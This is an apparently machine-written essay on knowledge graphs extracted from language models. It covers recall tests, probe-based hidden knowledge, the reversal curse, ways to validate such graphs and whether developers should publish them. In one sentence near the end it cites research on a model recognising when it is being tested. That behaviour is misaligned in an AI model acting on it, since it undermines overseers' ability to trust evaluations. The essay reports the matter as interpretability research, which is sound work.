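To test whether a model held a fact, the researchers showed it the Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer appears, then had it complete the sentence or answer a question about it. To test whether it could recall the fact without the text, they asked four short questions. For example, two asked where Oasis first played, and two asked which band first played at the Boardwalk. A model passed only if it answered all four correctly more often than not.

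The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, held 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall a quarter to a third of them when they had to answer immediately. Reasoning before the answer cut the failures to 11% or 12%. Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro held 94.5% of the facts from the least-read pages but could immediately recall only 63% of those, compared with 85% for the most-read pages. A short entry for a little-known enzyme may therefore reflect poor recall more than missing knowledge.

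Rewording the questions made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons. If that also holds for crawls, letting the model reason would extract more of its knowledge than rewording the questions.

Reasoning helps language models recall even facts that need no working out. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found two causes in *Thinking to Recall*. The first is the extra computation, which helps even when the text is meaningless. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think", repeated to the same length, its accuracy on a set of hard factual questions was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. The second is that the model recalls related facts as it reasons, and these lead it to the answer. When the researchers put a short list of such facts in the prompt and switched reasoning off, the model kept most of the benefit.

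A crawl may get some of this benefit anyway, because each triple in a list can help the model recall the next. It may also share the drawback seen in the same experiments, where invented facts in the reasoning made an invented answer more likely. This could explain why errors come in groups, as when GPT-5.4 gave a house the wrong architect and then a town and county to match.

"Lower bound" is a fair description for true facts, but a graph can also overstate what a model believes. If the prompt suggests 50 facts and the model holds only 20, it may make up the other 30 on the spot. Many of the triples that appeared in only one of the ten Babylon runs look more like guesses than beliefs.

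### Answers that a model ranks first but never gives

Some knowledge may stay out of reach however often people ask. In an earlier study, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for facts that a model holds but doesn't express. They defined knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones:

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer)

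Some scores came from the model's output, such as the probability that it generates an answer, or that it replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. Another came from a probe, a simple classifier that the researchers trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the numbers that the network computes while it processes a question and an answer. They trained the probe on questions that were not in the test.

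One test question was which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, produced these scores:

| Answer | Right? | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
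| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. A crawl would probably store (Volvo B58, manufacturer, BMW), even though the network contains enough information to rank both Volvo answers above all the others.

The full test had about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers, and the researchers sampled 1,000 answers per question from each of three small models. The probe gave a higher K than any output score for every model and every relation. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts, so running a crawl ten times would not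 recover it.

Later studies suggest that much of this knowledge can also be read from the model's output scores. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave a very small model 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them invalid, and asked whether each one followed. It answered yes every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96. (AUC is the chance that a random valid case scores higher than a random invalid one, so guessing gives 0.5.) But the gap between the model's output scores for "YES" and "NO" gave an AUC of 0.89. The "YES" score was always higher, so the answer never changed, but shifting the cut-off raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a model with 8 billion weights, the probe's lead over the output scores was only 0.008.

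That experiment used logic puzzles and mazes, so it doesn't refute a result about recalling facts. *Inside-Out* had also compared its probe with output probabilities and still found a gap. Studies of error detection, a related task, report modest gains too:

- *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports that information from inside two models raised the AUC by between 0.002 and 0.060.
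- *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) puts the gain in accuracy at about three percentage points or less. It points out that whether an answer is correct depends on the world, so a network need not represent it.
- Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found across 14 models that output confidence accounted for 60% of the probes' signal on average. The output could not supply the rest.

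Hidden knowledge therefore seems real, but the amount varies with the model and the task. For people who build graphs, it is more useful to know that the output probabilities contain much that the text leaves out. Where a provider releases these probabilities, storing one with each triple would preserve some of this information with little effort. Graph builders could also take candidate statements from papers and ask the model whether each one is true, since it often recognises answers that it doesn't generate. But this would again limit the graph to things that somebody thought to ask.

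### Skills, numbers and confidence

Even a perfect crawl would cover only part of what a model has learned. Hu and colleagues note that their graph contains encyclopedic knowledge and leaves out knowledge of language and procedures. A triple can record that a method for purifying an enzyme exists, but not whether the model could guide someone through it or work out why a batch had failed.

Approximate quantities are also hard to store in a graph. Central Banking's *AI models ‘know more than they say’* reports on Bank of England research on information that prompting may not bring out. In its example, a model may not be able to state the share of mortgages in arrears in Orange County, California, but the numbers inside the network can still help to estimate it. A triple needs a definite value, so a rough sense that arrears are higher in one county than in another has no obvious place in the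 graph.

The graph also doesn't show how confident the model is in each triple, so (Volvo B58, manufacturer, BMW) looks as certain as (aspirin, inhibits, cyclooxygenase-1). Hu and colleagues suggest asking the model how confident it is and dropping triples below a threshold. That makes sense for a graph about the world, but in a graph about the model it would be better to keep the doubtful triples and store the confidence with them, because an expert may want to see where the model is unsure.

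### Marriages that the graph records in one direction

Marriage is a convenient test of whether gaps come from the crawl or from the model, because the missing statements are easy to identify. Only 16% of the spouse statements in GPT-4.1's graph have a counterpart in the other direction. In GPT-4o-mini's graph, only 8,000 of 318,000 (2.5%) do. The same graph has 61,000 statements about parent companies, but only 6,000 of them have a matching statement about a subsidiary.

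To check whether GPT-4.1 knew these statements but the crawl had missed them, Ghosh and colleagues asked it directly for 100 of the missing spouses. The model gave the right name in 9% of cases, returned nothing in 13% and made up an answer in the rest. If this sample is typical, asking about every missing counterpart would raise the share from 16% to about 24% (16 + 0.09 × 84). Most of the gap therefore seems to come from the model rather than the crawl.

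The 9% should be interpreted with caution because the original statements can be false. For example, GPT-4o-mini invented a spouse for the cartoonist Jorge Cham, so there is no real marriage to recall. Some counterparts may also be in the graph under another name. The sample contains only pairs for which the crawl had already failed to produce the reverse statement, so 9% is not GPT-4.1's success rate on reverse questions in general.

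A model that has learned from text that A is B often can't answer when the question starts from B, a weakness researchers call the reversal curse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that swapping two names is a fair test only if the reversed statement follows from the original. "Oasis is a band" doesn't imply that a band is Oasis. Marriage can be tested this way because if A is B's spouse, then B is A's spouse.

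There are two accounts of what happens inside the model when a question is reversed. Calderon and colleagues attribute the difficulty to recall. Without reasoning, GPT-5 could recall 83% of the facts it held when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Reasoning reduced this gap from nine points to two. When the models could choose from a list, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, so the models apparently held the connection but could not always produce the name. The other account is that the network stores the two directions as separate entries. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied training methods that reduce the reversal curse, and their measurements were consistent with separate storage even where the methods worked.

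The two accounts could both be partly right, but they have different consequences for a graph. If GPT-4.1 could pick the right spouse from a list, a one-sided triple understates what it has stored. If it stores only one direction, the one-sided triple is accurate, and adding the reverse would make the graph describe the model less accurately. Putting the same 100 questions in multiple-choice form, with plausible wrong names, would help decide between the two accounts. Meanwhile, anyone who adds the missing direction of each marriage should label those triples as inferred.

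### Testing a graph against its model

A graph that describes a model well should predict what the model does. Researchers can test this by having people who haven't seen the graph write new questions, then comparing the answers the graph implies with the model's own. Most of the questshould concern statements on which the graph and a reliable reference disagree. Anyone with an encyclopedia could predict that a model will name Paris as the capital of France, so that answer reveals little about the graph. It would be stronger evidence if GPT-6-Luna, whose graph wrongly puts the wings of the Transamerica Pyramid near its base, made the same mistake when a tourist asked it to describe the building.

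The test should also include tasks that depend on a fact without mentioning it, such as choosing a drug for a patient at risk of clots, to show whether the model uses the facts it stated. A graph extracted from another model is a useful comparison because it should predict this model's answers less accurately.

Researchers could also test the graph by editing 100 false facts into an open model, running a fresh crawl and counting how many appear in the graph. If the crawl covered the right subjects and found 60, its detection rate for such facts would be roughly 50% to 70%, allowing for sampling error. Researchers would first need to check each edit with several direct questions, because edits often fail when the wording changes. They would also need to crawl the unedited model several times, since two ordinary runs can differ in about half their names.

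*ThinkEval* (2025) describes a similar procedure. It builds a graph of a model's own knowledge around a chosen fact, edits the model, and then questions it again on material from the graph. The procedure is meant to detect leakage, where a model can still work out the old fact from related facts that the edit didn't change. Because it is designed to evaluate editing methods, it assumes that the graph describes the model, an assumption that planted beliefs would test.

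### Looking inside the network

People with access to a model's weights can test what causes an answer by changing the numbers at one point in the network and checking whether the answer changes. "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT", which introduced the editing method ROME, used this approach to locate facts. If the answer changes, that is evidence that the model uses the information at that point. A probe alone doesn't provide this evidence, because it may detect information that never affects the model's output.

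Internal methods can also detect things that arise only during a particular conversation. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda cites Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises that someone is testing it (evaluation awareness). A crawl for facts about the world would not reveal this.

Nanda's team now works on problems where it can test its progress on current models, and checking a graph could be one of them. A graph covers millions of subjects, but it records only what the model states. An internal method can examine what is active inside the model while it handles one input. To check the aspirin triple, researchers could train a probe for cyclooxygenase-1 and see whether it responds while the model answers a question about blood clots. They could then alter the activity the probe detects and see whether the answer changes.

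Questioning has a large practical advantage because it works on closed models. Ghosh and colleagues analysed GPT-4.1 without access to its weights and found that recorded deaths became much rarer from June 2024, when OpenAI says the model's training data ends.

They also noticed that the years 1753 and 1758 appear unusually often, because GPT-4.1 had listed them as the years in which scientists described many species. In those years, Carl Linnaeus published the books that biologists treat as the starting points for the scientific names of plants and animals. Few people would have designed a probe or a benchmark to look for this pattern, so it is a good example of the hypothesis-free discovery that *Epistemic Twins* promises.

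### Whether every model should ship with a twin

A developer could afford to publish an extracted graph with each major model, since the three large crawls cost between $3,500 and about $14,000 in calls. Companies withdraw old models, and outsiders can then no longer question them, but they could still consult the graphs. If developers used the same extraction method each time, scientists could also see which statements had changed between versions, as long as they allowed for variation between runs.

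Auditing a graph for sensitive information is appealing but risky. Ghosh and colleagues searched the relation names in GPT-4.1's graph for eight kinds of potentially sensitive information. They found phone numbers for two subjects and an email address for one, and concluded that such identifiers appeared only for public entities. Religion appeared for about 82,000 people, mostly those for whom it was relevant, such as bishops and rabbis. They noted that this analysis does not formally guarantee privacy.

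A graph with nothing dangerous in it could easily reassure people too much, because a published graph can show that a model makes a certain statement but not that the model lacks dangerous knowledge. A model may hold a private address that a determined attacker could extract even though no crawl does. Safety training can also make a model withhold facts from the crawl, as may have happened when GPT-5.4 returned empty lists for many people. Instructions for making a weapon would be even easier to miss, since procedures don't fit into triples.

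Developers would also have an incentive to choose settings that flatter their own models. A cautious prompt produces a smaller graph with fewer errors, which could make a model look more accurate than a rival. An independent group should therefore set the prompt and run the crawl, or at least repeat part of the crawl.

With these safeguards, releasing a graph seems worthwhile, as long as its label describes it as a record of what the model stated under particular conditions. The label should give the prompt, the reasoning setting, the number of runs, and the results of a recall test and a prediction test. Calderon and colleagues put the cost of their full recall test at about $500 for a frontier model, much less than the cost of a large crawl. Calling a graph a "twin" of the model is a stronger claim, and should require showing that the graph predicts the model's mistakes on questions that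 weren't in the crawl.
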